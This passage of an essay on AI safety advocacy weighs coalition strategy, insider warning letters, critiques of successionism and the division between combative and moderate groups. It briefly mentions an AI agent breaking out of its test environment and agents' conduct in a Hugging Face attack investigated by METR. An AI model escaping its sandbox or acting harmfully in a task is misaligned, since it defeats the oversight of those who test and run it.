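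Anton Leicht fears that the movement would become an "omnicause", a campaign about everything, and that legislators would drop extinction risk from any law they passed. He thinks safety advocates' best assets are their experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could destroy both. McCoy calls this outlook "anti-politics". He says Congress will act on AI anyway, and the groups that take part will decide what the law contains. He adds that extinction already ranks last among the public's concerns about AI, so it may need other causes to get any attention.

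Safety advocates may already have lost control of their name this way. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, people who feared extinction first called their work "AI safety", until groups with smaller concerns adopted the term to borrow its authority. They switched to "AI alignment", and the same thing happened. Yudkowsky then coined "AI Notkilleveryoneism", which is hard for other groups to adopt. A movement can benefit when others copy its vocabulary, but legislators might then pass an "AI safety" law that does nothing about extinction.

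Whether this matters depends on what advocates demand. A law to protect children from chatbots may be worth having, but it would not affect the most advanced research. A moratorium on data centres might slow that research in the United States and move some of it abroad. Independent safety tests could catch both a chatbot that encourages suicide and an agent that breaks out of its test environment, so a coalition can campaign for them without anyone giving up their main concern.

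The coalition would also have to overcome an older quarrel between people worried about AI's existing harms and people worried about future ones. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes how the pause letter of March 2023, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, exposed this emerging conflict of identity. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded the accelerator behind the Frame Fellowship, told Transformer that no solution could benefit him if "brown people don't have a voice". Giving them a voice means letting them change the movement's priorities, and they will not stay long if safety advocates want them only to add numbers.

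### Warnings from insiders

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter supporting pacing AI development. Insiders know the technology and usually own shares or hope to, so a slowdown could cost them money. Signing together also protects them, because a company can dismiss one dissenter more easily than hundreds. Two months later, Dario Amodei used nearly the same phrase for his essay, although employees and executives could have reached the idea separately.

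The letter seems to have provoked less hostility than Jacob Coxon did in September. Tyler Johnston charted a wave of attacks after Coxon resigned, but reported no similar wave in July. The letter probably reached far fewer people, though, and appeared before AI risk dominated the news. A fair test would compare hostile replies per reader for insiders and outsiders who made the same request in the same week.

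Once insiders attract attention, opponents attack them like other safety advocates. In October 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #189* that opponents were making personal attacks on "anyone and any group associated with any form of AI safety", with effective altruism as the main target. "Anyone" is surely too strong, but the attacks on Coxon and METR fit his description.

Insiders also face distrust from people who dislike the AI industry. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?*, written in the week Coxon resigned, accuses those who warn of extinction while continuing to build AI of wanting the public to accept the technology as inevitable. On this view, a warning shifts the discussion from whether to build AI to how to build it, and also advertises the technology's power. The article also questions whether Coxon gave back the money he made, but he left before any of his shares vested. The complaint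 about inevitability is harder to answer for insiders who stayed, since a call for pacing assumes that the work will go on. They can reply that a slower pace is more achievable than a halt, but they would be more convincing if they said what would make them stop.

### Giving people something to support

Sigal Samuel argues in Vox that critics of successionism need to offer an attractive alternative, because successionists are answering a moral and even spiritual question about what humans should become. The usual alternative comes from humanism, which holds that people can flourish through their own efforts and are responsible for doing so. Samuel thinks its common form is too static. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* asks people to "remain profoundly human", and she interprets this approach as accepting technology that cures disease but not technology that enhances the species.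 But humans have never stopped changing, as when farming altered the shape of their jaws.

Samuel replies to successionism that nothing has value from a cosmic viewpoint. Things are always valuable to someone, "and we're valuable to us". This undercuts Faggella's argument that humanity should give way to a better carrier of consciousness, because he needs a standard of "better" that doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. But a conscious AI would presumably be valuable to itself, and Samuel's principle alone doesn't settle a conflict between its interests and ours. Her principle also sounds like the preference for one's own species that Larry Page called speciesism. A humanist can answer that people may refuse to be replaced without claiming a right to mistreat other minds.

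A positive message may win wide agreement, as the Pope's call for moral discernment did. But Samuel's version could strain the alliance against AI replacement, because "pro-human" unites people most easily when it is left undefined. She wants to discuss which changes to humanity are worth making, while the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* attacks people who would alter humanity as well as those who would replace it. Some of the declaration's religious supporters would probably reject enhancement altogether.

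The commenter who wrote about bakers and anthrax under Kulveit's essay suggested another approach, building institutions that people trust without a slogan. As a small example, METR published an independent investigation of what the agents had done in the Hugging Face attack, and its representative Chris Painter testified to the Senate about such incidents on 30 September. Senators could question him about facts regardless of their views on effective altruism.

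But METR can't close an AI company the way a food inspector can close a bakery. The journalist Robert Wright, Shapira's co-host, said the AI companies' main promise that autumn, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, amounted to policing themselves, and he doubted it would be very substantive. People trust bread partly because somebody can stop its sale. AI inspectors will get that power only if legislators grant it, so advocates still need a campaign to persuade legislators.

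### Dividing the work

Some advocates might therefore campaign aggressively while others negotiate. The aggressive campaigns may help the moderates through the radical flank effect, but only if the public can tell the two groups apart.

The Center for AI Safety and John Sherman ended up with such a division by accident. After the centre parted with him over his remark about burning down laboratories, it said that such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman now campaigns through his own organisations, and Transformer notes that he still describes AI in intense terms. Each can now speak without committing the other to the same position, whereas if the centre had kept him, any legislator it met could have asked whether it agreed with him.

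Moderate groups have to be independent of the groups that make the attacks. They have to say publicly which accusations they reject, including false ones against accelerationists, and have a specific law ready when pressure creates an opening. They can't secretly direct or pay for attacks that they disown in public. Leading the Future's links to false accounts show how such an arrangement looks once reporters find it. Sharing donors is a problem even when done openly, because critics can reasonably ask whether two groups with the same funder are independent.

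A combative group needs to make accurate charges against named people, firmly ban threats and violence, and put its own name on everything it publishes. Its members also have to tolerate criticism from moderates they regard as allies. If they treat every such criticism as betrayal, they will force moderates to choose between defending an insult and starting a feud inside the movement.

Even then, the division creates a problem for negotiators. The Humane League can offer a food company an end to its protests because it runs them. A moderate AI group that is independent of the combative ones can't promise that their attacks will stop. It can offer only what it controls, such as a public endorsement of a company's safety plan or support for a compromise bill. Those offers are worth something only while legislators and companies believe that the group's approval has to be earned.
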